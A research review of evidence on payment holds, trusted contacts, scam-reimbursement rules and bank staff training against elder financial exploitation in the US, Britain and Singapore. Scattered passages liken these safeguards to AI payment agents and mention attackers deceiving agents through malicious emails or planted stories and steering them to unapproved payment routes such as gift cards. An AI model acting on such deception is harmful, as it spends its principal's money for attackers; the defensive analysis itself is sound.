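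The main measure was the number of reports of elder financial exploitation that financial firms sent to the US Treasury. The data covered 3,139 counties from 2014 to 2020. Counties averaged 1.3 reports a month.

The estimated effect has grown between versions of the study. *Deputization* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2020) found that suspected cases fell by 4 to 6 percent. The final version, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2023, puts the fall at 15 percent of the average, according to Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, a summary from the university where two of the three researchers work. An August 2022 draft has nearly the same result (14.3 percent) and supplies most of the detail below.

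In that draft, the estimated effect of the Act was about 0.19 fewer reports per county per month, or roughly two a year. The 14.3 percent comes from dividing the monthly effect by the average of 1.3 reports. But by the end of 2020 the average had risen to 2.4 a month, and the same effect is about 8 percent of that. The percentage is therefore a less reliable guide than the number of reports prevented.

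The effect also took time to appear. Reports were 9 percent lower after one year and 23 percent lower after two, again compared with the average for the whole period. Firms first had to train staff and collect the names of contacts, and state officials had to tell them about the law. Colorado's regulator held 14 events for the industry in 2019 alone. Carlin and colleagues argue that the effect would have faded if firms had ignored their new powers, because criminals would have found out. It grew instead, at least over the first two years, for which the data are strongest.

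Falls were larger in counties with more investment advisers per head, and there were none in counties without advisers or brokers. The presence of brokers mattered less once the researchers accounted for advisers. They suggest this is because advisers know their clients better, whereas brokers often handle single transactions. However, FINRA's rules gave brokers in every state similar powers from February 2018. About 85 percent of advisers are also registered brokers, so many firms in the comparison states had these powers too, and the study may understate what the powers achieve.

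### Less abuse or less reporting

A firm must report a suspicious payment of $5,000 or more even if the money never leaves the account, so successfully holding a payment doesn't reduce the number of reports. That number would fall only if a relative was deterred from trying to take money, an adviser stepped in while the sums were small, or a call to the trusted contact showed that the payment was innocent. In the last case, there would be one fewer report even though no abuse had been prevented.

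To deal with this problem, Carlin and colleagues used financial crimes that local police had recorded in an FBI database, counting only those in which the victim lost money. They compared victims aged 65 and over with victims aged 50 to 64 in the same state and month. If a police force started recording crimes differently, the change would probably affect both age groups and cancel out.

Crimes against the older group fell by 3.9 percent after one year and 7.2 percent after two. An average state recorded 51 such crimes a month, so this is about two fewer a month after one year and about four fewer after two. The fall was larger for losses above $700, the median in the data. These losses are more likely to pass through an adviser or broker.

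The police figures are good evidence that calls to contacts did more than clear up false suspicions, because an innocent payment would not have been recorded as a crime with a loss. They are weaker evidence on other points because police learn only about reported crimes, and people rarely report their relatives. A daughter who hears from an adviser that her brother is taking their mother's money may settle the matter within the family, when otherwise she would have found out later and gone to the police. The forces in the database also covered only about a third of the US population in 2013.

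Another weakness of comparing age groups is that the gap would have widened if scammers had moved from people in their seventies to people in their fifties, even with no overall fall in crime. Such a shift is plausible for strangers but much less so for relatives, since a son who steals from his mother can't easily switch to a younger victim.

Other changes would have pushed the figures up. Training made staff more alert to exploitation, and some states, such as Maine, began requiring firms to report it to adult protective services. The figures fell despite these changes, which makes it more likely that abuse itself declined, although the size of the decline is uncertain.

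Rice Business lists credit cards among the products for which abuse fell significantly, which is harder to explain. Advisers and brokers seldom see credit card cases, so the researchers used them as a check on their method in the 2022 draft. Relatives who heard about the new protections may have become more cautious in general. Or something else may have changed in the adopting states, in which case the Act caused less of the decline.

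The study is also better evidence about relatives than about strangers. Reports fell at banks and, less clearly, at securities firms, whose reports at the time mostly concerned theft by family members and caregivers. They didn't fall at money services businesses, such as wire transfer companies, whose reports mostly concerned overseas scams. But those businesses rarely employ the advisers and brokers who received the new powers, so the study leaves largely open whether holds work against strangers. A relative may see a letter about the safeguard and give up. Someone sending malicious emails to thousands of AI agents probably won't know which of them have a hold on their payments, and loses little by trying.

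### Isolated customers, and which power mattered

The Act had a larger effect where older people were more isolated. Carlin and colleagues measured social ties by county, using the density of Facebook friendships, the number of religious congregations per head, and an index that includes volunteering and attendance at public meetings. On all three measures, reports fell less in counties with closer ties. Their explanation is that friends and neighbours there were already watching over older people, so an alert adviser added less than in places where nobody else was watching and the adviser became the capable guardian.

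These data describe counties rather than individuals, and a widow with no visitors may live in a very sociable town. Also, only about 56 percent of Americans aged 65 and over used Facebook. One related measure showed the opposite pattern, with larger falls in counties that had more religious adherents per head. Still, the main pattern supports the idea that a safeguard helps most where there are no others. An AI agent that pays bills overnight with nobody watching is in a similar position.

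States introduced payment holds and trusted contacts in the same law, so the study can't measure their effects separately. The head of Alabama's securities division told the researchers that nine out of ten cases there were handled by reaching out to a trusted contact. The 2022 draft includes this remark twice, with the official describing the hold as a last resort in one place and as a deterrent in the other.

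If Alabama is typical, most of the protection comes from the phone call to the trusted contact. This is hard to reconcile with the finding about isolation, because isolated people should have fewer contacts to name. Both could be true if the typical contact is a son or daughter who lives far away and hears nothing until the adviser calls. The power to hold a payment may also make the call more effective, since it gives the family time to talk before the money is sent. But the Alabama evidence is one official's estimate, and nobody has tested calls and holds separately.

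Carlin and colleagues found no sign that advisers abused their new powers. Customer complaints and regulatory actions against them did not increase. This is reassuring about dishonesty, but complaints are a poor measure of honest mistakes, because a customer whose payment arrives ten days late may be annoyed but never complain to a regulator.

### Britain's reimbursement rule

Britain gave banks and other payment firms a financial reason to prevent scams. Since 7 October 2024, they have had to repay victims of authorised payment scams up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The sending firm may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning. Neither exception applies if the customer's vulnerability made the scam harder to resist.

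The rule covers transfers within Britain through the two main bank payment systems. It leaves out international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and, in most cases, transfers between a customer's own accounts.

Many large banks were already repaying victims under a voluntary 2019 code. In 2023, members of the code repaid 68 percent of the money their customers lost, while most other firms repaid 17 percent. Under the code, the receiving firm generally paid nothing, even though the fraudster was using one of its accounts. The new rule therefore changed liability far more for firms outside the code than for its members, and it also changed liability for every firm that received stolen money.

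The Payment Systems Regulator commissioned Frontier Economics to review the regulator's own policy, and the *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* was published in July 2026. The consultants collected data from 23 firms that handle 95 percent of the relevant payments, and interviewed firms, consumer groups and others. They compared the policy's first year with April to December 2023, before the regulator settled the final rules. After adjusting for the summer peak in fraud, they found that losses fell by about 21 percent, or £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million transferred fell from £181 to £116.

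UK Finance, by contrast, recorded a rise in authorised scams in 2025, but it dates cases differently. It counts a case when the firm closes it, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the scam happens. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. When Frontier Economics used the date of the claim and left out investment scams, its figures broadly matched UK Finance's.

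To make the comparison fair, the consultants included only losses that victims reported within six months, which made up about 80 percent of the total by value in 2023. The 21 percent fall therefore applies to scams that people discover fairly quickly, such as paying for goods that never arrive. We can infer little from it about long investment scams. If losses from those scams fell by the same proportion, the total reduction would be £91 million a year, but the data can't yet show whether they did.

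The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month, a smaller drop than in their value. The number rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly because of smaller scams. Some fraudsters seem to have asked victims for several small payments instead of one large one, as Moore expected they would if banks limited large transfers.

### Whether the British rule caused the fall

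Every British firm came under the rule on the same day, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group like the American states that didn't adopt the Model Act. Instead, it examined whether fraud fell most where the rule had changed incentives most.

The firms with the highest rates of scam payments before the policy made the largest reductions. Some firms had received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total payments, as others. The five firms with the highest rates cut them by 52 to 94 percent, while the five with the lowest cut them by at most 23 percent, and some of those made no reduction. The pattern was similar for money that customers sent to scammers. The five firms with the highest rates cut them by 43 to 88 percent, while results at the five with the lowest ranged from a 36 percent reduction to a 64 percent increase.

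The pattern fits the theory, but part of it would probably have appeared without the rule. Firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to look better in the next because bad luck contributed to the first result. Some of the firms here were also young companies with basic fraud controls, which they might have improved under ordinary pressure from regulators. Frontier Economics acknowledges this second explanation and doesn't claim to know how much of the £73 million the rule produced.

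The estimate may also be too low. It uses 2023 as a guide to what would have happened without the rule, but fraud might have grown as more people paid online and criminals made more use of AI. The consultants consider this likely but cannot quantify it.

### How liability changed what firms did

The interviews show cause and effect more clearly than the totals do. One firm that had never joined the voluntary code estimated that its fraud losses could rise from a relatively small amount to £15 or £20 million a year. Its chief executive led a review of its controls, and the firm then added new detection models, clearer warnings, closer monitoring of incoming money and a system for holding suspicious payments until someone had checked them. It told Frontier Economics that its financial exposure was "the main driver behind the investment." Its losses were about half the forecast, even though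 its payment volumes grew considerably.

Payment holds were one of the main differences between newly liable firms and those that had already been repaying victims. Six of the 12 newly liable firms introduced or changed them, compared with two of the other 11. The two groups differed less in overall activity, with newly liable firms reporting about eight significant improvements each and the others about seven.

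For firms that already repaid their customers, the rule mattered most for the payments they received. A large bank said it would have gone ahead with its plans for outgoing payments anyway. But having to share the cost of incoming fraud made it easier to argue internally for spending to tackle "mule" accounts, which criminals use to receive stolen money and pass it on. The bank said that without the rule, it would not have taken on a major project of this kind alongside its other work.

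A receiving bank looks for accounts that behave like mule accounts and can freeze the money before anyone moves it, without speaking to the victim. This protection works the same way whether the sender is a pensioner or an AI agent, as long as the receiving bank checks for such accounts. Stopping the money early matters because sending firms got back only 16 percent of the value of eligible claims.

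From October 2023, the regulator had also published figures on how the largest banking groups handled scams, hoping to embarrass them into improving. Firms used the figures to compare themselves with competitors, but few described them as a reason for investing, and there was no clear evidence that customers left the banks that did badly. Having to pay was a much stronger motive, though firms also mentioned others, including protecting customers and the cost of dealing with fraud after it happens.

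Some of the evidence comes from what firms told consultants working for their regulator, so it may overstate the influence of the regulator's policy. But the largest changes came where the new costs were largest, as one would expect if the firms were telling the truth. Companies that build AI agents must also decide how much to spend on controls, and their decision may depend on whether they or their users pay when an attacker deceives the agent.

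Bank liability could also have made customers careless. Frontier Economics found no evidence of this. Firms rejected about 3 percent of claims by value because the customer had not been careful enough, and 0.5 percent because the claim was fraudulent. However, firms said the standard of caution was hard to apply, and some suspected more false claims than they could prove. The first year was also a weak test of this effect, because only 24 percent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the policy existed.

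### Costs and displaced fraud

Preventing fraud and running the scheme cost firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year. Most of this, £31 million to £42 million, went on detection and prevention. The total that firms repaid to victims hardly changed. They repaid a larger share of losses, 65 percent compared with 54 percent before, but there were fewer losses to repay. (The regulator's figure of 88 percent is higher because it leaves out claims that the rule doesn't cover.)

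Subtracting these costs from the £73 million reduction in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. The benefit would be smaller if some of that fraud simply moved elsewhere. Losses on international scam payments, which the rule doesn't cover, were stable for several years but rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Most of the people the consultants interviewed believed that criminals had moved at least some of their activity to payments outside the rule.

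Frontier Economics calculated that if the rule had caused all of this £39 million increase, and slow-to-surface scams had fallen by another £18 million, the total reduction in fraud would be £52 million (73 + 18 − 39). After costs, the result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The consultants still think the policy probably did more good than harm, because they expect fraud would otherwise have grown. The calculation also leaves out the distress victims avoid when a scam fails, which the consultants could not put a monetary value on.

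Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. The growth began well before the rule took effect, so displacement can explain only part of it. Many of these payments are already in the main figures, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

Attackers will probably behave similarly towards AI agents. If an agent needs approval for a bank transfer but not for a gift card purchase, attackers will presumably ask it to buy gift cards.

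### The British power to delay payments

Another British law took effect on 30 October 2024, about three weeks after the reimbursement rule began. It lets a payment firm that suspects fraud or dishonesty delay an outgoing payment by up to 72 hours beyond the usual deadline to investigate. The government wanted to help firms deal with complicated cases while disrupting as few genuine payments as possible.

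This is the closest British equivalent to the American hold, but the regulator did not ask Frontier Economics to evaluate it. Because the two laws took effect so close together, the 21 percent includes any effect of the longer delay. Each law's effect may also depend on the other, because a firm that must repay the victim has a reason to use the extra time, which improves its chance of avoiding the repayment.

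Firms did say they were stopping more payments. One told the consultants that it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before" and admitted that customers found this a nuisance. Another said it concentrated on customers it considered likely targets, including older people with large balances who were not comfortable with technology. That spares most customers the inconvenience, but older people wait more often for access to their own money. Businesses worried that a delayed payment could leave staff without their wages.

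Some customers were grateful once they understood why the firm had intervened, and one firm said it had learned to stop fewer genuine payments over time. But Frontier Economics could not say how much inconvenience the holds had caused across the market, because firms did not supply comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were genuine.

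## Evidence from records and victims' accounts: what happens when a payment is stopped

In Minnesota, a state agency decides whether to freeze an older customer's money. Banks, police officers, adult protective services, friends and relatives report suspected exploitation to the Department of Commerce, which investigates and can place a temporary hold on the account. The department therefore has figures on how many suspected cases it examined and how many ended in a hold, whereas British firms did not supply such figures.

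In 2022, it took 700 calls and opened 286 cases. It placed holds in about 70 of them, a quarter of the total, and protected $2.9 million, or roughly $40,000 per hold. More than two-thirds of the reports concerned scams by strangers, on which the study of American state laws provided little evidence. The Minnesota holds probably kept money from strangers in many cases, as well as from relatives.

The department left the other accounts alone for several reasons. Sometimes it could not substantiate the report, or the customer was under 65 and did not count as vulnerable. In other cases, someone had already found another way to stop the customer responding to scammers, so a case without a hold could still be a success. The department referred only about one case a month to the police or agencies such as the FBI, which suggests the holds saved money without putting many scammers at risk of arrest.

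The $2.9 million is the amount the holds stopped from leaving, which may differ from what customers would have lost without them. Some might have changed their minds anyway, and others may have paid the scammer once the hold expired. The system also protects only people someone reports. Black, Hispanic, American Indian and Asian residents made up a much smaller share of the people in the reports than of the state's population.

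### Singapore's "cognitive break"

Singapore's seven major retail banks use an automatic trigger instead. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025) describes the rule, which covers accounts holding at least S$50,000. If a digital transfer would bring the total sent within 24 hours to more than half of the balance, the bank either rejects it or holds it for 24 hours, and does the same with every later payment. A customer with S$80,000 could send S$30,000 in the morning without delay, but another S$15,000 that afternoon would trigger the rule.

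The bank immediately tells the customer, through its app or website, that it is holding the money and explains how to cancel. If the customer does nothing, the bank sends the held money a day later. To have it sent sooner, the customer can verify the payment by phone, at a branch or at a cash machine, depending on the bank. Standing orders and payments to recognised billing organisations are exempt.

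The association calls the wait a "cognitive break" for people who ordered the payment themselves. It is mainly a cooling-off period, because the money goes through unless the victim changes their mind. The option to verify an urgent payment has the same weakness.

The rule does not cover cash withdrawn from branches or machines. It also appears to leave a gap for patient scammers. A victim with S$80,000 could send exactly half, leaving S$40,000, which is below the level at which the rule applies. The banks also hold payments on other grounds, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

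Some customers disliked the delays. According to Fintech News Singapore, one wrote to *The Straits Times* to object to a hold on a transfer to their own account at another bank. The banks and the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, replied that a bank cannot confirm who owns an account elsewhere, and that scammers have moved money through victims' own accounts before dispersing it.

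### Why the police figures cannot show what the holds did

The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) compares the first half of 2026, when the rule was in force, with the first half of 2025, when it was not.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported scams | 19,644 | 16,821 |
| Total losses | S$500.2 million | S$410.6 million |
| Scams in which the victim made the transfer | 78.8% | 80.8% |
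| Median loss per case | S$1,682 | S$1,350 |
| Average loss per victim aged 65 and over | S$35,374 | S$42,347 |

Total losses fell by 17.9 percent, but the average loss among elderly victims rose by about a fifth. Fewer older people reported scams, yet their combined losses barely changed, from roughly S$104 million in the first period to S$103 million in the second. These totals are estimates, calculated by multiplying the number of cases by the elderly share of victims and their average loss.

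The figures do not show that the holds caused either trend. Scam cases had already fallen by 26 percent in the first half of 2025, before the rule existed. All the major banks introduced it on the same day, so, as with the British reimbursement rule, there is no comparison group.

Many other measures arrived at about the same time. Courts began sentencing scammers to caning, phone companies limited how many SIM cards one person could hold, and the government ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation. The banks added waiting periods before customers could raise their transfer limits or change their contact details.

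Most cases were also too small for the holds to matter much, since 69.5 percent involved less than S$5,000. The police saw scammers continue to collect cash, gold and luxury watches in person, which a hold on digital transfers cannot prevent. The rise in the average loss among elderly victims could even result from stopping smaller scams, because removing small losses raises the average of those that remain.

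### Victims who go on believing

Singapore has a stronger measure for people who insist on paying. Under the Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, the police can order banks to restrict the accounts of a victim who still believes the scammer after officers have tried to change their mind. The victim must then apply to the police to withdraw or transfer money.

Singapore's police had issued 12 of these restriction orders by 15 February 2026 (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025*, 2026). They lifted one early because they judged the person was no longer likely to pay the scammer. Two ended only because they had reached the legal maximum of five extensions, and the other nine were still in force. By the end of June, the total had risen to 18.

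The two longest orders are the clearest evidence in these records that time alone doesn't always lead victims to realise they are being deceived. The police kept extending the orders, presumably because they thought the victims would still pay, even though officers had explained the scam to them. In the earlier calculation of how many frauds a hold stops, these victims' chance of realising the truth is close to zero. A 24-hour wait would only have delayed their payments.

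Such cases seem to be rare. The police issued 18 orders in a year but recorded nearly 17,000 scams in six months. Many other victims apparently do listen. In three operations in early 2026, the police and banks texted more than 9,180 people they had identified as victims, and the police estimate that this averted S$99.5 million in losses. That estimate depends on guesses about what the victims would otherwise have paid, but it suggests that new information helps many people who might not be helped just by waiting.

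In the most stubborn cases, the bank protects the victim by refusing to make the payment, which works even if the victim doesn't change their mind. A similar block would work on an AI agent whose context still contains the attacker's story.

### Barry Heitin's second firm

Refusing a payment protects a victim's money only if the victim cannot take the money elsewhere. Barry Heitin, a 76-year-old retired lawyer, lost about $740,000 to men who posed as staff of his retirement plan, his bank and the US tax authority. The New York Times' *How One Man Lost $740,000 to Scammers Targeting His Retirement Savings* reports that they convinced him he was moving his savings to safety and helping to catch a ring of thieves. They called him every day for nearly three months and told him to keep the operation secret from everyone, including his three adult children.

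His adviser of more than 20 years did question him. As the scammers had coached him to, Heitin said he was buying a property in Canada as a surprise for his children. The bank made some calls and found that the property had not been sold and nobody had inquired about it. Heitin then said he wanted to buy gold, and the bank asked him to come in.

Before the meeting, one of the scammers read Heitin a list of five people who might have leaked his personal information, ending with his adviser. Heitin arrived on the defensive and pressed the staff for his money, but they refused. The bank had no trusted contact on file for him and tried to get him to name one, but by then he was too deeply involved in the scam.

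In response, the scammers had Heitin's retirement account transferred to another firm. He emptied the new account, which held $834,000, in less than two weeks, and the firm asked him no questions. A gold dealer later told him about another customer whom scammers had tricked into buying gold, but he still went ahead.

A 76-year-old woman in Rhode Island faced almost the same scheme, but in her case the second firm stopped the payment. KFF Health News' *Banks Are Becoming Bulwarks Against Scams for Vulnerable Seniors* reports that a man posing as an investigator told her to move about $250,000 out of her investment account, supposedly to buy property. Her adviser wanted more information about the property before approving the transfer, so the man sent her to her bank for $70,000 in cash instead. The teller quietly messaged the branch manager, who had known the woman for years. The manager took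 her aside to talk, they called the police, and she lost no money.

Reporters chose these two cases because they make good stories, so they are weak evidence of how often second firms catch such scams. The same Rhode Island branch later let an older woman withdraw $9,000 for a kitchen renovation, and the money went to a scammer. But the two cases show why Singapore's banks are wary of transfers to a customer's own account elsewhere.

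Heitin believed in the investigation through three months of waiting and worry. He stopped believing when a New Jersey detective, who had found his name on a receipt for gold, called and told him he was probably the victim of a scam. He said he felt something close to relief. The timing may have helped, because he already wanted the operation to be over and most of the money had gone.

### Charlotte Cowles's husband

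Charlotte Cowles, a personal finance columnist in her forties, lost $50,000 to a scam in a single day. *The Day I Put $50000 in a Shoe Box* (Cowles, 2024) describes how it began with a call about fraud on her Amazon account. The caller passed her to a supposed federal investigator and then to a supposed CIA agent, who told her to withdraw the money. She carried the cash to the pavement outside her apartment, with her phone to her ear, and waited for a stranger's car.

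The columnist told Tuchman (2024), in *Financial advice columnist shares warning about phone scams*, that the deception built up over five hours on the phone. She was probably convinced because the callers knew her Social Security number. According to Clark (2024), in *Finance columnist goes viral after admitting to being scammed out of $50,000*, they also told her to say nothing to her husband, because he might have stolen her identity.

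Fewer than 12 hours passed between the first call and the handover. Cowles seems to have realised that evening that she had been scammed, when the caller's colleagues kept putting her off. A one-day hold would probably have prevented the loss. But Singapore's hold does not cover cash withdrawals, and most American hold laws protect only older or vulnerable adults.

In both cases, the scammers gave the victim a reason to distrust the person most likely to intervene. This undermines a safeguard that relies on the victim to confide in someone, but it is less effective when the bank calls a trusted contact itself. Cowles's husband would have known that he had not stolen her identity, even if she had come to suspect him. The bank would have needed to get his number, and permission to call him, before the scam began.

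### Who names a trusted contact

Most American investors have not given that permission. In 2024, Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,861 people with investments outside retirement accounts for *Investors in the United States*. Fifty-three percent had not named a trusted contact, 42 percent had, and the rest did not know. The share who had named one was up from 36 percent in 2018, when brokers first had to ask for one.

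Of the investors without a contact, 81 percent could not recall anyone asking them to name one, though some may have forgotten a question buried in the paperwork for a new account. Forty-nine percent were willing to name one, 28 percent were not and most of the others were unsure. If everyone who was willing did so, the share of investors with a contact would rise from 42 percent to about 68 percent. That is probably optimistic, because people often agree in surveys to things they never do.

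Dealing with someone at a firm seems to encourage people to name a contact. Seventy percent of people who often traded through an adviser or someone else at their firm had named one, compared with 39 percent of those who often traded online. The two groups overlap, and people who want an adviser may also be more willing to involve others in their finances. Still, people who trade alone online are also less likely to have an adviser who would notice an odd withdrawal.

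A FINRA official named Wrona offered other explanations in ThinkAdvisor's *Here's What a 'Trusted Contact' Is, and Isn't* (2023). Some customers wrongly think the contact could trade or make decisions in their account. Others worry about privacy or put the task off. Wrona also said some firms had not emphasized trusted contacts enough, which fits the survey better than the idea that customers are refusing.

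Knowing more about finance does not seem to make investors more likely to name a contact. Janus Henderson, an investment company, analyzed FINRA data on 2,046 investors and found that those who scored higher on a test of basic financial concepts were less likely to have named one, while those who rated their own knowledge highly were more likely to have done so. Perhaps people who understand investments think they can also recognize a scam, although the result for self-rated knowledge counts against this explanation.

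In *Statement of Christine Kieffer*, Kieffer (2026) told a US Senate committee that FINRA has proposed letting customers name one contact for all their accounts at a firm. This would save some paperwork, but it would not have helped when Heitin moved his savings to a different company.

### When the contact is the thief, or there is nobody to name

The safeguard can fail if the customer names the person who is stealing from them as their contact. About a third of the reports in Minnesota were about friends or relatives, who are also the people customers would naturally name. If the bank calls that contact about a suspicious withdrawal, the thief learns that staff have noticed and can vouch for the payment.

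Even a contact who has done nothing wrong so far can pose a risk because, as Moore points out, notice of a large payment reveals how wealthy the account holder is. For a joint account, the obvious contact is the other holder, who may be a controlling partner.

American firms can reduce the danger by choosing not to call a contact they suspect, but they can't make that choice if notices are automatic. In 2026, Singapore's state retirement savings fund began letting members appoint up to two people who receive copies of messages about important transactions. These messages go out whether or not anyone is suspicious, so they could reach an honest relative in time, but they would also keep a dishonest one informed about the member's money. Appointing two people helps if the second is honest and independent of the first.

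Some customers have no suitable contact, and others have relatives but would rather not involve them. The woman in Rhode Island still had not told her family how close she came to losing much of her savings, because she felt like a fool. Someone in her position might more readily accept a call to a stranger whose job is to assess payments than a call to her children, which is another argument for the professional contacts that Moore proposes. An empty space on the form is also poor evidence that a customer is alone, since Heitin had three children and no contact on file.

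Most of these problems don't arise when an agent's contact is its principal, because the principal already owns the money and can't steal it by approving a payment. But if the agent works for a company, the employee who approves its payments may be defrauding the company, and is then much like the dishonest relative.

### The freedom to make a bad choice

Banks used to put more weight on customers' independence. Pamela Teaster, who studies elder abuse at Virginia Tech, told KFF Health News that the banks' approach was to let adults make poor choices if they had the capacity to make them. Independence matters because most people would resent having to justify a gift or an investment to a bank clerk, and a hold based on age can suggest that the customer is no longer competent.

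Moore responds to the worry about implying senility by saying that most victims show no sign of dementia or other age-related problems. Cowles, for example, showed none. A bank can apply a rule like Singapore's without judging the customer's age or mind, because the rule depends on the balance and the size of the transfer.

A stronger reply is that a deceived person is not getting what they chose. Heitin wanted to protect his savings and help the authorities catch thieves, and his payments did neither. The bank that refused him served his wishes better than the firm that followed his instructions. A short hold also does little harm to a customer who turns out to be right, since in Singapore it delays their payment by only a day.

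That argument justifies stopping a deception, but not a choice that the bank merely thinks is foolish. Older people also lose money by following investment fads or borrowing too much, with no criminal involved. A bank often cannot tell at first which kind of case it has, so a few days' delay for checking is easier to justify than a long freeze.

Singapore's restriction orders are the hardest case for the argument, because the victims have heard the evidence and still want to pay. Ten of the first 12 victims had to ask the police for money for daily expenses. The police approved the requests, but having to ask is humiliating for an adult. A member of parliament asked whether banks could instead set transaction limits or let automatic bill payments continue. The minister answered that this would require major changes to the banks' systems and was not a priority. The restrictions were therefore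 tighter than protection required, for a technical reason. But an order can be extended only five times, so the police cannot use the same order to control someone's account indefinitely.

People object less to restrictions they choose themselves. By June 2026, about 589,000 customers in Singapore had used a feature called Money Lock to make nearly S$49 billion unavailable for digital transfers, an average of about S$83,000 each. Customers have been more enthusiastic about precommitment than Loewenstein's theory would predict. But the banks promote the feature as protection against someone else accessing the account, which customers may find easier to accept than protection against their own decisions.

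The objection is weak for an agent, because the money belongs to its principal. The principal can therefore impose restrictions on the agent that would be degrading for a person, such as requiring approval for every payment indefinitely. These restrictions delay payments and take up the principal's time.

The objection applies again if someone other than the principal imposes the limit. Suppose Heitin had told an AI agent to buy the gold. An agent that refused, or a payment company that held the agent's order, would be overriding Heitin himself and would owe him the same justification his bank did.

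## Field trials of bank staff training and teller scripts

The woman in Rhode Island kept her money because a teller noticed something odd and knew whom to tell. AARP teaches both skills through BankSafe, a free online course for staff at banks and credit unions. Before launching the course nationally in 2019, AARP and Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology compared how much money trained and untrained employees kept from leaving customers' accounts.

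### A $15,000 withdrawal in Columbus, Ohio

AARP describes how one branch manager, India Pitts, used the course. A woman in her sixties came in visibly shaken and asked for $15,000 in cash to buy her husband a boat. A teller offered a cashier's check or a wire transfer, but she insisted on cash. Pitts took her to a private office and asked about the boat, but the woman couldn't give any details. After 20 minutes, the woman began to tell the real story. A man claiming to be a county sheriff had phoned to say she had missed jury duty and would be arrested unless she put $15,000 into a cryptocurrency machine at a local shop.

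Pitts asked the woman why the police would want her to put cash into a machine, and connected her with the bank's fraud department and the local police. Pitts also asked her to fetch her phone from the car, where the caller had been on hold for 40 minutes. Pitts says that was when it clicked: "Why would local law enforcement still be on the call?" Another question from the course is "What information have you shared with the fraudster?" The woman couldn't remember, so the bank opened new accounts for her. Some doubt remained until officers at the police station told her there was no warrant.

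A customer with a prepared lie can easily say yes when a teller asks whether a payment is genuine, but to answer an open question about the boat, she has to invent details. A private room makes it easier to talk, and the conversation delays the payment. Calling the fraud department or the police brings in people the scammer hasn't deceived. In its principles for staff training, the Federal Trade Commission advises firms to build a local network for this purpose that includes security staff, police and adult protective services.

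The BankSafe course takes about an hour, according to AARP's *Bank Tellers Can Help Fight Financial Exploitation, Study Finds*. In one game, customers' statements float up the screen and the player must pick out the suspicious ones before they disappear. In another exercise, staff choose between two things to say to a customer and find out at once which is better. In NAPFA's *AARP BankSafe*, a webinar for financial advisers, Jilenne Gunther, who runs BankSafe, says that other courses taught staff to recognise and report exploitation but skipped what to do in between.

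### The BankSafe trial

AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* reports the main results of the six-month trial, which involved 1,816 employees at nearly 500 branches of 82 institutions in 11 states.

| | Took the course | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Money stopped from leaving accounts | $900,915 | $54,384 |
| Money stopped per employee | $865 | $70 |
| Improvement in test scores | 133% | 33% |

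Trained employees also reported more than four times as many suspected cases. The trained group saved about 12 times as much money per employee as the untrained group. AARP sometimes says the trained group saved 16 times more money, but the per-employee ratio is fairer because the groups differed in size. Dividing each group's total by its amount per employee gives about 1,040 trained employees and 780 untrained ones.

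How employees ended up in each group matters more than the choice of ratio. Gunther calls the design "kind of like" a randomised controlled trial, in which half the staff took the course and half did not, though the split was closer to 57 and 43 percent. The summary that accompanies Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report* calls the study a pilot and does not mention random assignment. If employees or their managers decided who took the course, the trained group may have contained more people who already cared about fraud. AARP also says the trained employees "completed" the course. Leaving out people who gave up partway would favour the trained group even if the researchers had assigned employees at random.

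A single case may account for much of the difference. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* reports that one customer avoided losing $500,000 to a con artist, while the average victim in the study had less than $20,000 in the account. If the $900,915 includes that case, the trained group's total for all other customers was only $400,915, or about $385 per employee, which is five and a half times the untrained figure instead of 12 times. If the same customer had gone to an untrained teller who stopped the payment, the untrained group would have had the higher figure, at about $714 per employee.

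The number of suspected cases is less sensitive to one rich customer, but it depends on what staff consider suspicious. A teller who has just taken a course on exploitation may report a conversation that a colleague would not. The amount "saved" depends on the same judgement and, like Minnesota's total, includes any money that did not leave the account at the time.

Gunther says that when staff stopped the money, delays, temporary holds and extra questions helped most. But this comes from asking people about their successes, and staff may have used the same steps just as often when they failed.

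Both groups included people who had taken other training in the past year, so the trial largely compares BankSafe with what banks already offered, which makes the result more impressive. But a family member was the perpetrator in 70 percent of the cases in which staff saved money, and most of the course deals with perpetrators the victim knows. Like the research on state hold laws, the trial provides less evidence about fraud by strangers. AARP later estimated that $400 million had been saved since the course began, but that figure is partly a projection from this trial, so it adds no independent evidence.

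Researchers in Britain ran a randomised trial of training, though not in a bank. In *Educating novice practitioners to detect elder financial abuse*, Harries, Davies and colleagues (2014) asked 154 trainee health and social care workers to judge sets of cases online. Between two rounds, 78 of them studied an explanation of how experts use the information in such cases, while the other 76 continued without it. A later analysis of the same trial, *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse*, reports that the training improved their decisions, as measured against the experts' ratings. This is sounder evidence that people can learn to spot abuse, but the trainees did not have to deal with a frightened customer or protect anyone's money.

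### When the teller calls the police

The Banking Protocol lets staff at British banks, building societies, credit unions and post offices call in a police officer to talk with a customer. UK Finance reports that in 2025 the scheme led to 12,034 calls and 136 arrests, and prevented the theft of £58.8 million. Since it began in 2016, it has led to more than 81,000 calls and 1,662 arrests, and prevented £433 million in losses.

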